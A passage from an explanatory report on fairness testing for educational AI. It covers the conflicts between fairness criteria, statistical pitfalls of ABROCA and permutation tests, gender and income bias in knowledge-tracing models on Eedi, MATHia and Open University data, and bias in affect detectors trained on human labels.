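Statistical parity can show whether girls and boys get unequal amounts of extra practice, but not whether the practice goes to the students who need it. A tutor that flagged the 30 girls most at risk and 30 boys picked at random would pass the test. Gardner and colleagues object that the criterion can also prevent useful predictions. Women dropped out of some online data science courses more often than men, and a model that had to satisfy statistical parity could not predict this difference, even though staff would need to know about it to help those women.

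Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), takes the outcome into account. It consists of two equations:

P(flag | will fail, girl) = P(flag | will fail, boy)

P(flag | will pass, girl) = P(flag | will pass, boy)

If both equations hold, girls and boys who are heading for the same result are equally likely to be flagged. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) notes that equalised odds has an advantage over statistical parity because a perfect model always satisfies it, even when one group fails more often. A weaker version, equal opportunity, keeps only the first equation. It suits cases where missing a student who needs help is much worse than helping one who doesn't.

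Equalised odds applies to one cut-off at a time. In a business course, one of the online courses Gardner and colleagues studied, the ROC curves for women and men crossed at four points. The model could satisfy equalised odds at those points but had wide gaps elsewhere. This matters if a school uses one cut-off for a reminder email and a stricter one for private tuition. A model can also fail equalised odds when ABROCA is zero. In the example with the halved probabilities, a tutor using a cut-off of 0.5 flags every boy who will fail but no girls.

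### Calibration by group

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens: of the students with a probability of 0.3, about 30% fail. Calibration by group requires this of girls and boys separately. For every probability s,

P(fails | s, girl) = P(fails | s, boy) = s

A calibration test would expose the halved probabilities, because girls rated 0.45 would fail as often as boys rated 0.9. Calibration is important for a tutor with a fixed mastery threshold. If an estimate of 0.95 means a 95% chance of mastery for boys but 85% for girls, the tutor moves too many girls on before they are ready.

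A model can be calibrated without distinguishing between individuals within a group. If 40% of girls and 20% of boys will fail, a model that gives every girl a predicted failure risk of 0.40 and every boy 0.20 is perfectly calibrated for both groups. With a cut-off of 0.3, the tutoring system would flag all the girls, including the 60% who will pass, and none of the boys.

### Why the criteria conflict

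Suppose 40 of 100 girls will fail, and 20 of 100 boys. For both groups, a model catches 75% of those who will fail and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, so equalised odds hold. The model flags 42 girls (30 correctly and 12 wrongly) and 31 boys (15 correctly and 16 wrongly), so statistical parity does not hold. Flags are also correct 71% of the time for girls but only 48% of the time for boys, because fewer boys will fail, which means fewer correct flags and more wrong ones.

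A developer could change the number of boys wrongly flagged to meet a different criterion. The table shows the options if the model still correctly flags 15 of the 20 boys who will fail.

| Group and criterion | Wrongly flagged | All flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 12 of 60 (20%) | 42 | 71% |
| Boys, equalised odds | 16 of 80 (20%) | 31 | 48% |
| Boys, flags equally reliable | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | 21 | 71% |
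| Boys, statistical parity | 27 of 80 (34%) | 42 | 36% |

Making the flags equally reliable means that a girl who will pass is nearly three times as likely as such a boy to get an unnecessary flag. Equalising the number of flags puts the extra burden on the boys. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind these figures:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

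FPR is the false positive rate, TPR is the true positive rate, p is the base rate (here the share of the group that will fail), and PPV is the share of flags that are correct. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The program's maker replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In the data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants had reoffended, so an imperfect program with equally reliable ratings had to make errors at different rates for the two groups.

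Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities, without any cut-off. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for those who will fail, and equal average scores across groups for those who will pass. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

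In the example, calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, 0.4 for girls and 0.2 for boys. Let a be the average score of students who will fail and b the average score of students who will pass, and suppose both averages are the same for girls and boys. Then 0.4a + 0.6b = 0.4 for girls, and 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.2 for boys. The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, so everyone who will fail has a score of 1 and everyone who will pass has a score of 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

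How much the conflict matters for gender therefore depends on the subject. Suppose a model with the error rates above flagged students at risk of scoring below the PISA 2025 baseline. In mathematics, where the base rates are similar, its flags would be right 65% of the time for boys and 68% for girls, a difference few teachers would notice. In reading, where many more boys than girls are below the baseline, its flags would be right 69% of the time for boys and 56% for girls.

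No calculation can settle which criterion to give up. Verger and colleagues pass on advice from the wider literature. Equalised odds suits cases in which people trust the recorded outcome. Calibration reflects the perspective of a decision-maker, such as a teacher, who sees only the score and needs it to mean the same for every student. Statistical parity and MADD make most sense when past bias may have distorted the outcomes.

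### Items that are harder for one group

In a tutor, the recorded outcome is usually whether a student got an item right, and the item itself may be unfair. Researchers on educational testing, who have studied bias since the 1960s according to Baker and Hawn, look for differential item functioning. An item has it if girls and boys of equal ability have different chances of getting it right:

P(right | ability θ, girl) ≠ P(right | ability θ, boy)

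Girls may do worse on an item because they know less about the topic, so a lower success rate alone does not show that the item is unfair to them. A common method is to match girls and boys who have the same total score on the test and compare their success on the item within each matched group. If boys still do better, something other than the skill may be responsible, such as a story about football league tables in a question on ratios. But if most of the items favour boys, the total score favours them too, and matching on it hides the problem. Students using an adaptive tutor also do different items, so their totals are not directly comparable.

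A model can pass the other tests and still misjudge what students know if the items are biased. Suppose 60 of 100 girls and 60 of 100 boys understand ratios, and the items that test them are about football. Among students who understand ratios, 90% of boys and 70% of girls answer an item correctly, and among the rest, 20% of each group guess correctly. In total, 62 boys and 50 girls answer correctly. A model that has learned from earlier football items might predict a 62% chance for each boy and 50% for each girl. These predictions match each group's share of correct answers, so the model is calibrated for both groups, and its ABROCA is zero. But a tutor that treats the predictions as a measure of understanding will underrate the girls. MADD would register a difference between the groups, but could not show whether the items or the students' knowledge caused it.

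### How chance inflates the measures

Even a fair model rarely has an ABROCA of exactly zero. In *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers and Baker (2024) simulated models that were equally good for two groups, with a true AUC of 0.8, and ran each simulation 1,000 times. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 students in the test data, 0.04 with 500, and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 students, 97.5% of the values were above about 0.03, so a researcher could easily have reported a difference that did not exist.

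Small samples inflate ABROCA because its formula takes the absolute value of the difference between the two groups' ROC curves. In small samples, the curves differ and cross by chance. Subtracting one AUC from the other partly cancels these chance differences, but ABROCA adds them all up. Borchers and Baker found that the inflation was worse when one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data, and worst when both did.

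This affects how to read the Open University results. The test data for the social science course had 1,590 students, and only about 12% of those on the course were men. Chance alone would produce an ABROCA of roughly 0.02 to 0.04 there, so the order of the best models on that measure may mean nothing. MADD also adds up absolute differences, and in a simulation by Verger and colleagues it was off by about 0.08 with 403 students and by 0.03 with 2,981, on a scale of 0 to 2. Errors of that size can't account for a MADD of 1.72.

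A permutation test, the shuffling method that Cock and colleagues used on their networks, shows whether a value is larger than chance would produce. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, recommends it because the ABROCA values produced by chance do not follow any standard distribution, so ordinary tests such as the t-test are unsuitable. The researcher shuffles the labels "girl" and "boy" among the students many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a higher ABROCA than the real groups do. Shuffling also removes any difference in failure rates between girls and boys, so the test is only approximate when that difference is large.

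Borchers also calculated the power of this test, which is the chance that it detects a real difference. With 1,000 students in two equal groups, power reached the usual 80% target only if the true AUCs differed by 0.1 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.05 often took well over 2,000 students. If 90% of students belonged to one group or had the same outcome, even 2,000 students were too few to detect a difference of 0.1.

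Tutoring data raise a further problem, because each student supplies many answers. If ten girls and ten boys answer 50 questions each, the data set has 1,000 answers but only 20 students, and one unusual girl accounts for a tenth of the girls' data. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, an audit of knowledge-tracing models, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) therefore resample whole students. They draw students at random, allowing repeats, keep all of each student's answers, and recalculate ABROCA. They do this 200 times and take the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. Because ABROCA can't be negative, the interval will lie above zero even for a fair model. They use permutation tests for significance and shuffle the labels by student as well.

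An audit of several models, groups and data sets also needs a correction for the number of tests. Dang and colleagues ran 44 tests. If every model had been fair and the tests independent, there would have been a 90% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The team used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings at or below 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/44, the next with 0.05 × 2/44 and so on. The largest p-value that meets its limit counts as a finding, and so do all the smaller ones.

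With 200 shuffles, as in this audit, the p-value can't fall below about 0.005, while the strictest limit is 0.0011. A single real difference therefore could not have passed the correction, however large it was. The fifth limit is the first above 0.005, so either at least five of the 44 tests would count as findings or none would. Several thousand shuffles would allow p-values low enough to meet the strictest limit.

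### "The model passes, therefore it is fair"

A developer whose model has passed one of these tests may conclude that the tutor is fair to girls and boys. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The recorded outcomes are equally accurate for girls and boys.
2. The test measures the kind of difference that would harm students.
3. The data were sufficient to detect such a difference.
4. The tutor will serve similar students and use the predictions in the same way.
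5. Fair predictions lead to fair tutoring.

Biased items are only one reason why outcomes may be inaccurate. Baker and Hawn give the example of a model that predicts violence at school. If teachers report a behaviour in one group of students but overlook it in another, the model will learn their prejudice, and a test against their reports will confirm its predictions. The way researchers define an outcome can also change the result of a fairness test. In their university data, Dang and colleagues counted scores of 70 or more as correct, instead of using the official pass mark of 40, because nearly 96% of the scores were passes.

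Which difference between groups would harm students depends on what happens to the students the model flags. If they get good individual help, the students the model misses lose out, so the true positive rate matters most. The false positive rate matters most if flagged students get an hour of dull exercises instead. All six measures compare groups, so they can miss unfairness to an individual. Counterfactual fairness addresses this by testing whether the prediction for a particular girl would have been different if she had been a boy. It requires a causal model of everything that gender affects, from reading habits to confidence, and few researchers have one. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) warns that ABROCA and MADD are not directly comparable with it.

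Fairness tests often have too little data. Test sets in research on higher education rarely exceed 2,000 cases, according to Borchers, and groups such as girls from one ethnic minority often number in the hundreds. A non-significant result from such a sample is weak evidence of fairness. A confidence interval is more useful because it shows how large a difference could still be consistent with the data.

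Fairness tests assume that a tutor will be used with similar students and for similar purposes, but this often stops being true after development ends. Schools in a country with a different gender gap may adopt the tutor, or schools may find new uses for its predictions. Baker and Hawn describe a disengagement detector that was designed to help teachers support students, but that a school then uses to grade participation. Wrongly flagging a student as disengaged then lowers their grade instead of prompting unnecessary encouragement.

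Finally, fair predictions do not guarantee fair tutoring. If the extra exercises suit boys better than girls, boys will gain more even if the model's predictions are perfectly accurate. Conversely, a measurable difference in accuracy may have no effect on learning if the tutor corrects its mistakes within a few problems. Borchers and Baker write that researchers know little about how the differences that ABROCA measures affect students in practice.

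## Knowledge tracing: are mastery estimates less accurate for one gender?

Developers usually fit knowledge-tracing models to girls and boys together, and the models may fit one group better. Researchers have checked this on two mathematics platforms, MATHia and Eedi, and on Open University course records. In mathematics, most of them found almost no difference in accuracy between girls and boys. The exception is a study of Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) on Eedi data, which reported a gender bias, although other researchers found almost none on the same platform.

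### Bayesian knowledge tracing, step by step

BKT has four parameters for each skill:

- L₀, the probability that a student has the skill before practising
- T, the probability of learning it at each step
- G (guess), the probability of a right answer without the skill
- S (slip), the probability of a wrong answer despite having it

If L is the current estimate of mastery, the predicted chance of a right answer is

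P(right) = L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G

Once the student has answered, Bayes' rule gives a revised estimate, L′:

after a right answer, L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

after a wrong answer, L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

The model then adds the chance that the student has just learned the skill:

next L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

Suppose L₀ is 0.40, T is 0.15, G is 0.25 and S is 0.15 for adding fractions. Lena, the twelve-year-old with the mathematics tutor, gets her first problem wrong and the next two right.

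| Answer | Estimate before | Predicted chance of a right answer | After Bayes' rule | After adding learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.40 | 49% | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Right | 0.25 | 40% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Right | 0.60 | 61% | 0.84 | 0.86 |

One more right answer would take her to 0.96, past a mastery threshold of 0.95. A wrong one would take her back to 0.62.

A boy with the same three answers would also get 0.86, but this equal treatment can still produce unequal errors. Suppose boys who have the skill slip 25% of the time and girls who have it slip 5% of the time. A model fitted to both groups would estimate a slip rate of about 15%. If Lena and the boy each got the next problem wrong, both would drop to 0.62. With the right slip rate for each group, the boy would drop only to 0.72 and Lena would drop to 0.40, so the shared rate underestimates his mastery and overestimates hers.

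### Answer speed and the slip parameter

In *Improving Model Fairness with Time-Augmented Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Barrett, Day and Gal (2024) found that Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) was biased by gender and by income support on Eedi, an online platform for school mathematics. They attribute the bias to a slip parameter that ignores how fast a student answered. They report that their time-augmented model, which accounts for response speed, was significantly fairer and no less accurate.

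The fullest account of the mechanism is *An exploration of bias and fairness in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, an undergraduate thesis by Day (2023), one of the three researchers. It focuses on income support because that is where the bias was largest. It mentions failures in how the model handles gender but gives neither their size nor their direction. Its numbers therefore show how a fixed slip parameter could cause bias, but not whether that bias disadvantages girls or boys.

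Day fitted BKT to the answers of 3,934 students aged 12 to 13 and tested it on another 984. Nobody can observe mastery directly, so the thesis uses a stand-in: a student's longest run of right answers on a topic, with runs of 3, 5 and 10 as increasingly strict standards. Among students who met a standard, Day divided the average mastery estimate of those without income support by the average for those with it. A ratio of 1 would mean equal treatment. (The thesis calls these odds ratios, but they are ratios of average probabilities.)

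| Longest run of right answers | Ratio with ordinary BKT | Ratio with speed-adjusted slip |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| At least 5 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| At least 10 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

Students on income support therefore got lower estimates than others who had met the same standard. But some of the 1.32 is probably a real difference in knowledge. Three right answers in a row is an easy standard, and the students who meet it vary widely in how much they know. If more of the strongest ones come from better-off families, even a perfect model would give that group a higher average. The ratio shrinks as the standard gets stricter, which fits this explanation. Across all students, including those who met no standard, estimates for the income-support group were 30% lower. That group did only 16% worse by the loosest standard but 30% worse by the strictest, which leaves almost no bias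 by the strictest standard.

Day gives two reasons for blaming answer speed. Students on income support gave 32% of the answers that took under a minute but only 23% of the slower ones. Other students' success rate was also 1.21 times theirs on the quick answers, compared with 1.12 times on the slower ones. Day suggests that students on income support have less time and more interruptions at home, so they rush and make mistakes on material they know. A model with a fixed slip probability then treats rushed and considered errors as equally strong evidence that a student doesn't know the material.

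The repair multiplies the slip parameter by 2.5 for answers that took under a minute, by 1.5 for those between one and two minutes, and by 0.5 for anything longer. With Lena at 0.86 and a slip of 0.15, one wrong answer would have these effects:

| Time taken | Slip | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BKT, any time | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Under 1 minute | 0.375 | 0.79 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 0.225 | 0.70 |
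| 2 minutes or more | 0.075 | 0.48 |

A right answer given in under a minute earns slightly less credit, raising her mastery estimate from 0.60 to 0.82 instead of 0.86.

The adjustment cut the excess in Day's ratios roughly in half, which Day presents as evidence that ignoring speed causes the bias. That conclusion is too strong, because the new model also differs from ordinary BKT in using parameters averaged over all subjects instead of separate ones for each subject. Day made this change because scaling slips by speed made the estimates unstable, and notes that the change itself made the new model more accurate and fairer. The published comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from accounting for speed.

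The new model also gives everyone higher mastery estimates. Its squared error fell from 0.227 to 0.176 by the loosest standard and rose from 0.195 to 0.242 by the strictest. Raising two estimates by the same amount brings their ratio closer to 1 without narrowing the gap between them. For example, estimates of 0.60 and 0.50 have a ratio of 1.20, but adding 0.20 to both lowers it to 1.14.

The timing data are crude as well. *Instructions and Guide for Diagnostic Questions* (Wang, Lamb and colleagues, 2020) reports that Eedi's public records give times only to the minute. Under its guidelines for writing questions, a student should be able to answer a good question in under ten seconds. A five-second guess and fifty seconds of careful work can therefore look identical in the log. A quick wrong answer may also come from a student who lacks the skill and is clicking at random, and a higher slip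 probability makes the mastery estimate for that student less accurate.

If the mechanism does apply to gender, ordinary BKT underrates the group that rushes. In the Decimal Point game, which has click-through questions, that group would probably have been boys. Whether boys also rush on Eedi is a separate question, because the quiz records that the models use there don't include second tries at the same question.

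### Near-equal accuracy in MATHia

MATHia, a mathematics tutor with more than 600,000 American students each year, uses BKT to decide when students have practised enough. Zambrano, Zhang and Baker (2024), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors*, analysed a school year of data from 5,856 students in one district in the north-eastern United States, who had worked through an average of 433 problems each. They fitted BKT to three quarters of the students at a time and predicted the answers of the remaining quarter.

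AUC was 0.782 for boys and 0.783 for girls.

Mastery estimates could be equally accurate on average for girls and boys but less accurate for, say, Hispanic girls, so Zambrano and colleagues also looked at combinations of gender and ethnicity.

| Group | Boys' AUC | Girls' AUC |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| Hispanic | 0.784 | 0.785 |
| White | 0.777 | 0.782 |
| Asian | 0.770 | 0.769 |
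| Multi-race, non-Hispanic | 0.774 | 0.784 |

The largest gender gap is 0.010, in a group with 133 boys and 140 girls. The district recorded only seven students as non-binary, too few to analyse.

The same team tested a detector of careless errors, which BKT calls slips. The method estimates the probability that an error was careless using the student's next two answers on the same skill. Lena's estimate was 0.40 when she gave her first wrong answer. Because she got the next two problems right, the method puts the probability that she already had the skill at 73%. If she had got both wrong, it would have been 3%. A tutor can't use future answers while a student is working, so the researchers trained a second model to reproduce these probabilities from what had already happened, such as hint requests, time spent and earlier errors.

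The detector's output correlated with the look-ahead probabilities at 0.838 for boys and 0.842 for girls. Training it only on girls lowered the correlation for boys slightly, to 0.835, and training it only on boys lowered the correlation for girls to 0.837. So in this district, a model can learn from one gender's behaviour to tell careless errors from ignorance in the other.

Zambrano and colleagues offer several reasons for the good result. The data set was large, and all the students attended schools in one district, so their schooling was similar. MATHia's developers have also spent over two decades adjusting its content to suit BKT, partly by changing items that the model predicted badly. A new tutor's untested items would not have been adjusted in this way.

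These tests also could not have detected some kinds of error. The carelessness labels come from BKT, so if BKT's slip estimates were wrong for one gender, the detector would reproduce the error and still score well. AUC also would not have revealed the problem if BKT had underestimated every boy's chance of success by ten percentage points.

### A small average bias and a large one in a single skill

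A model can be fair on average but poor on particular skills. Stinar, Lee and colleagues found this pattern in *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, which used two years of MATHia data from 8,549 students. They compared students by reading level, not gender. An existing model estimated each student's reading ability from their first few minutes in the software, and the study classed the weakest quarter in each year as "emerging readers".

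Over the 50 most widely used skills together, prediction errors were about the same size for both groups. In 2021–22, the actual average success rate was 69% for emerging readers and 78% for the others. BKT predicted 71% and 75%, so it slightly overestimated emerging readers' success and slightly underestimated the others'. Stinar and colleagues describe the gap between the two predictions as a small bias against emerging readers, but the actual gap was larger.

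The results differed for some individual skills. The predicted rate of mastery was 26 percentage points lower for emerging readers on "apply exponent", but less than one point lower on "geometric transform". Predictions were lower for emerging readers on 36 of the 50 skills. Part of the 26-point gap must reflect real differences in success, and the largest gap among 50 skills will always be partly due to chance. But even when Stinar and colleagues compared students whose answers had turned out the same, predictions on "apply exponent" were an average of 18 points lower for emerging readers.

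Stinar and colleagues suspect that some mathematics skills also require reading, which BKT does not model. A student who can handle exponents but misunderstands the question then looks like one who can't handle exponents. Because many more boys than girls are weak readers, wordy mathematics problems may cause BKT to underrate more boys than girls. Testing this hypothesis would require analyzing each skill by gender.

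### Four deep models

Deep knowledge tracing replaces BKT's four parameters per skill with a neural network that has a million or more adjustable weights. The four best-known designs differ in how they use a student's past answers. DKT, the oldest, processes the answers in order and updates a single running summary after each one. DKVMN instead keeps a table with a slot for each underlying concept and updates the relevant slots. For each new question, SAKT works directly from the earlier answers, giving most weight to those most relevant to the skill being tested. AKT does the same but gives older answers less weight, to roughly model forgetting, and adds a difficulty value for each question. The other three, in the versions that Dang and colleagues audited, identify a question only by its skill.

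The audit used the Open University's records and the larger of Eedi's two public data sets, which has nearly 16 million answers from 118,971 students. The table shows the results for gender.

| Model | AUC on Eedi | Gender ABROCA on Eedi | Gender ABROCA, Open University | Women's AUC minus men's, Open University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.765 | 0.002 | 0.018 | −0.018 |
| DKVMN | 0.757 | 0.003 | 0.018 | −0.018 |
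| SAKT | 0.757 | 0.003 | 0.015 | −0.015 |
| AKT | 0.807 | 0.004 | 0.019 | −0.018 |

The Eedi result is strong evidence that any gender difference in ranking is tiny. The test set contained 9,291 girls and 8,702 boys, with about 130 predictions per student, and none of the confidence intervals for the difference goes above 0.006. Only AKT had a p-value below 0.05. The comparison leaves out about a quarter of the test students, who had no recorded gender or one other than female or male.

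A separate study of Eedi data supports the same conclusion. In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) ran DKT, SAKT and AKT a hundred times for each prediction, each time with a random part of the network switched off. The more the hundred results varied, the less certain the prediction. They proposed referring the least certain 20% of predictions to a teacher, and these were wrong about one and a half times as often as the rest. The share referred was between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and students of unspecified gender. It varied much more with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones. Equal uncertainty doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, but if the models had far less information about one gender, a larger share of that gender's predictions would probably have been referred.

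#### The Open University result

The models were less accurate for women than for men at the university. The difference in AUC nearly equals ABROCA, so the women's ROC curve lies below the men's almost everywhere. A gap of 0.018 means about two more wrongly ordered pairs in every hundred. At a cut-off of 0.5, true and false positive rates differed between women and men by at most 1.7 percentage points. After correction for the audit's 44 tests, the difference remained significant for three of the four models.

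These records are weak evidence about tutoring software. Each "answer" is a whole course assessment, and each assessment counts as a separate skill. The models made only seven or eight predictions per student, compared with over a hundred on Eedi, so they had little history to use. Using a few earlier marks to predict whether an adult will do well on the next assignment is closer to forecasting course results than to tracing whether a child can add fractions.

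The result also depends on what counts as a right answer. Dang and colleagues repeated the whole analysis with different marks.

| Mark that counts as correct | Gender ABROCA | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (official pass mark) | 0.032–0.039 | Yes, before correction for the number of tests |
| 60 | 0.007–0.014 | No |
| 70 | 0.015–0.019 | Yes |

The model has to predict something different at each cutoff. At 40 it must identify the 4% of submissions that fail, and at 70 the 30% or so that are less than very good. Women and men might differ in how predictable their failures are but not in how predictable their middling marks are. Chance could also explain the pattern, since it is hard to think of a stable difference between women and men that would make the effect disappear at 60 and return at 70. The confidence intervals at 70 are wide (0.009 to 0.031 for DKT), so the values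 at 60 and 70 may not really differ. An auditor who tried only one cutoff would have reported a large bias, a small one or none, depending on the cutoff.

#### Question difficulty and unequal accuracy

AKT was the most accurate model on Eedi, but its performance also differed most between groups, mainly by income. Its ABROCA between students eligible for free school meals or similar support and those who weren't was 0.023, against 0.018 for the other three models. When Dang and colleagues removed only AKT's difficulty values for individual questions, its AUC fell from 0.807 to 0.766 and its income ABROCA fell to 0.018. Its gender ABROCA, which was already small, fell from 0.004 to 0.003 and was no longer significant.

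This experiment links both the extra accuracy and the extra inequality to the same component. Dang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the difficulty values reflect which groups of students tend to get which questions. Overall AUC rose by about four points and the gap between the income groups widened by half a point, so predictions for disadvantaged students probably improved too, but by less. The paper's claim that these students "pay" part of the price for AKT's accuracy is therefore poorly worded.

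Like reading-level bias in MATHia, income bias was concentrated in certain skills. Across 195 skills, AKT's median ABROCA was 0.029, compared with about 0.018 expected by chance, and the highest value for any skill was 0.122. Up to 39 skills showed a significant difference, although that count is probably too high because the test treated answers from the same student as independent. Dang and colleagues published this breakdown only for income. The gender value for Eedi as a whole is near zero, but predictions could still be worse for girls on one topic and for boys on another.

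### Why two studies of Eedi can disagree about gender

Barrett and colleagues found gender bias on Eedi and Dang and colleagues found practically none, but the two teams measured different things. The table compares the audit with Day's thesis, which describes the earlier team's approach in detail.

| | Day | Dang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 4,918, aged 12 to 13 | 118,971, of all school ages |
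| Model | BKT | DKT, DKVMN, SAKT and AKT |
| What the model estimates | Mastery of a topic at the end of the record | Whether the next answer will be right |
| Standard of comparison | Longest run of right answers | The next answer itself |
| Measure | Ratio of average estimates | ABROCA |

The two teams' results could both be correct and differ only because the teams used different measures. Suppose that among students who have mastered a topic, a model gives girls an average estimate of 0.80 and boys 0.72, because it multiplies every boy's estimate by 0.9. The ratio of the averages is 1.11, about the size of the income bias that Day found by the strictest standard. ABROCA is zero, because the multiplication doesn't change the order of the boys' estimates.

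Differences between the models could also explain it. BKT uses a fixed slip probability, while a deep network can learn from a student's earlier answers that the student often makes isolated mistakes and soon recovers. If the bias comes from unequal slip rates, a deep model might correct for much of it even without data on answer times.

The students and questions also differ. Day's student numbers match those of the smaller public data set, which covers 948 questions. The audit's data set has 27,613 questions, and Wang and colleagues say the two sets share none. Day tested on only 984 students and reports the ratios without confidence intervals, so a modest gender difference in those results could be due to chance. On income, where the bias was larger, both teams found that the model served poorer students less well.

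The audit's result is the more reliable of the two because it comes from far more students and includes significance tests. But it measures only whether the models rank girls' and boys' answers equally well. Calibration matters more for a mastery threshold, and the audit reports no calibration figures by gender. Running BKT and the deep models on the same Eedi students and comparing predicted with actual success rates for girls and boys would show whether one group's estimates are too low.

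## Detecting emotion and attention from logs, faces and posture

Affect detectors infer states such as boredom and frustration. Researchers can check a knowledge-tracing model against the student's next answer, but they have to train and test an affect detector on people's judgments of what a student felt at a given moment. If people judge girls and boys differently, the detector will learn to do the same and still score well when tested.

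### How researchers build an affect detector

Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues (2016), in *Using Video to Automatically Detect Learner Affect in Computer-Enabled Classrooms*, built detectors for Physics Playground, a game in which students draw ramps, levers and pendulums to get a ball to a balloon. Eighty girls and 57 boys, most of them 13 to 15 years old, played it in their school's computer lab with a cheap webcam on each monitor. The face-reading software is no longer on sale, but researchers still build detectors in much the same way:

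1. Trained observers label the students in class. They take the students in a fixed order and watch each one with side glances for up to 20 seconds. They judge from the face, voice, posture and progress on the screen, then record one emotional state. This procedure is called BROMP, and in two days it produced 1,767 labels.
2. Software turns the seconds before each label into numbers, called features. Here it estimated 19 facial muscle movements, such as a lowered brow, along with the position of the head and the amount of body movement. A detector based on logs uses counts of errors, attempts and hints instead.
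3. A classifier learns to separate one state, such as frustration, from all the others. Most states are rare, so the team added artificial examples to the training data by blending real ones.
4. The team tests the classifier on new students. Bosch and colleagues trained on two thirds of the students, tested on the rest, and repeated this 150 times with different random splits. Without this step, a detector could score well by recognising individuals.

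The detectors did well on delight (AUC 0.867) and off-task behaviour (0.816), but only moderately well on boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration (0.610 to 0.679). The frustration detector caught 59% of the moments when students were frustrated and wrongly flagged 37% of the others. Because students were frustrated only 14% of the time, about four in five of its flags were wrong.

### What observers recorded for girls and boys

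Observers recorded frustration more than twice as often in girls as in boys. The table gives the share of observations in each state. Observers recorded off-task behaviour separately from emotion.

| State | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 72.4% | 85.7% |
| Frustration | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| Boredom | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Confusion | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| Delight | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| Off-task behaviour | 6.3% | 2.8% |

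Girls may have found this game more frustrating, or they may have shown their frustration more openly. Observers could see whom they were judging, so they may also have interpreted the same expression differently in a girl and a boy. Before the study, each observer had to agree with a certified one at a kappa of at least 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That requirement screens out careless observers, but it doesn't detect a stereotype that both observers share.

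Suppose girls and boys are both frustrated 15% of the time, and observers notice 90% of the girls' frustrated moments but only 50% of the boys'. Their labels will then show frustration 13.5% of the time for girls and 7.5% for boys. A detector that reproduced these labels perfectly would trigger help for girls nearly twice as often as for boys.

The same problem arises in DAiSEE, a public collection of 9,068 ten-second webcam clips. Ten paid online annotators rated each clip for engagement on a four-level scale. *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-task Model* (Thiering, Zelkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the most common rating was "very high" for women and "high" for men. In Physics Playground, by contrast, the boys appeared more engaged. The direction of the difference therefore depends on the people, the activity or the labelling method.

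Thiering and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to tell whether the annotators favoured women or the women really were more engaged. They conclude from this that an ideal classifier would give both groups the same distribution of predictions, a form of statistical parity. That doesn't follow, because such a classifier would be wrong if the women were more engaged.

Their uncorrected network rated 43% of the women's images "very high" and 23% of the men's, which would be a MADD of 0.40. It also rated men as less engaged than women on a small test set with equal numbers of each at every level of engagement. To correct this, the team trained a second network to recognise gender and penalised the engagement model for using similar weights. The distributions of ratings for women and men became almost identical, but the F1 score for recognising "very high" engagement in women fell from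 0.50 to 0.37. Overall accuracy was 48%, slightly below the 49% from labelling every image "high". If the original labels were biased, some of this loss is not real, but nobody has relabelled the clips to check.

### Training on one gender and testing on the other

Bosch and colleagues found that detectors trained on one gender worked about as well, on average, on the other. Across the five emotional states, the average AUC was 0.730 when detectors were tested on the other gender and 0.724 when they were tested on the same one. The team left out some of the girls' data to make the two training sets the same size. If girls and boys expressed emotions very differently, a detector trained on one group would do badly on the other.

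The averages combine tests on girls with tests on boys, and separating them reveals two differences.

| State | Tested on girls, trained on girls | Tested on girls, trained on boys | Tested on boys, trained on boys | Tested on boys, trained on girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration | 0.612 | 0.621 | 0.683 | 0.700 |
| Engagement | 0.666 | 0.656 | 0.679 | 0.688 |
| Boredom | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.708 | 0.692 |
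| Confusion | 0.768 | 0.691 | 0.659 | 0.775 |
| Delight | 0.905 | 0.920 | 0.880 | 0.872 |

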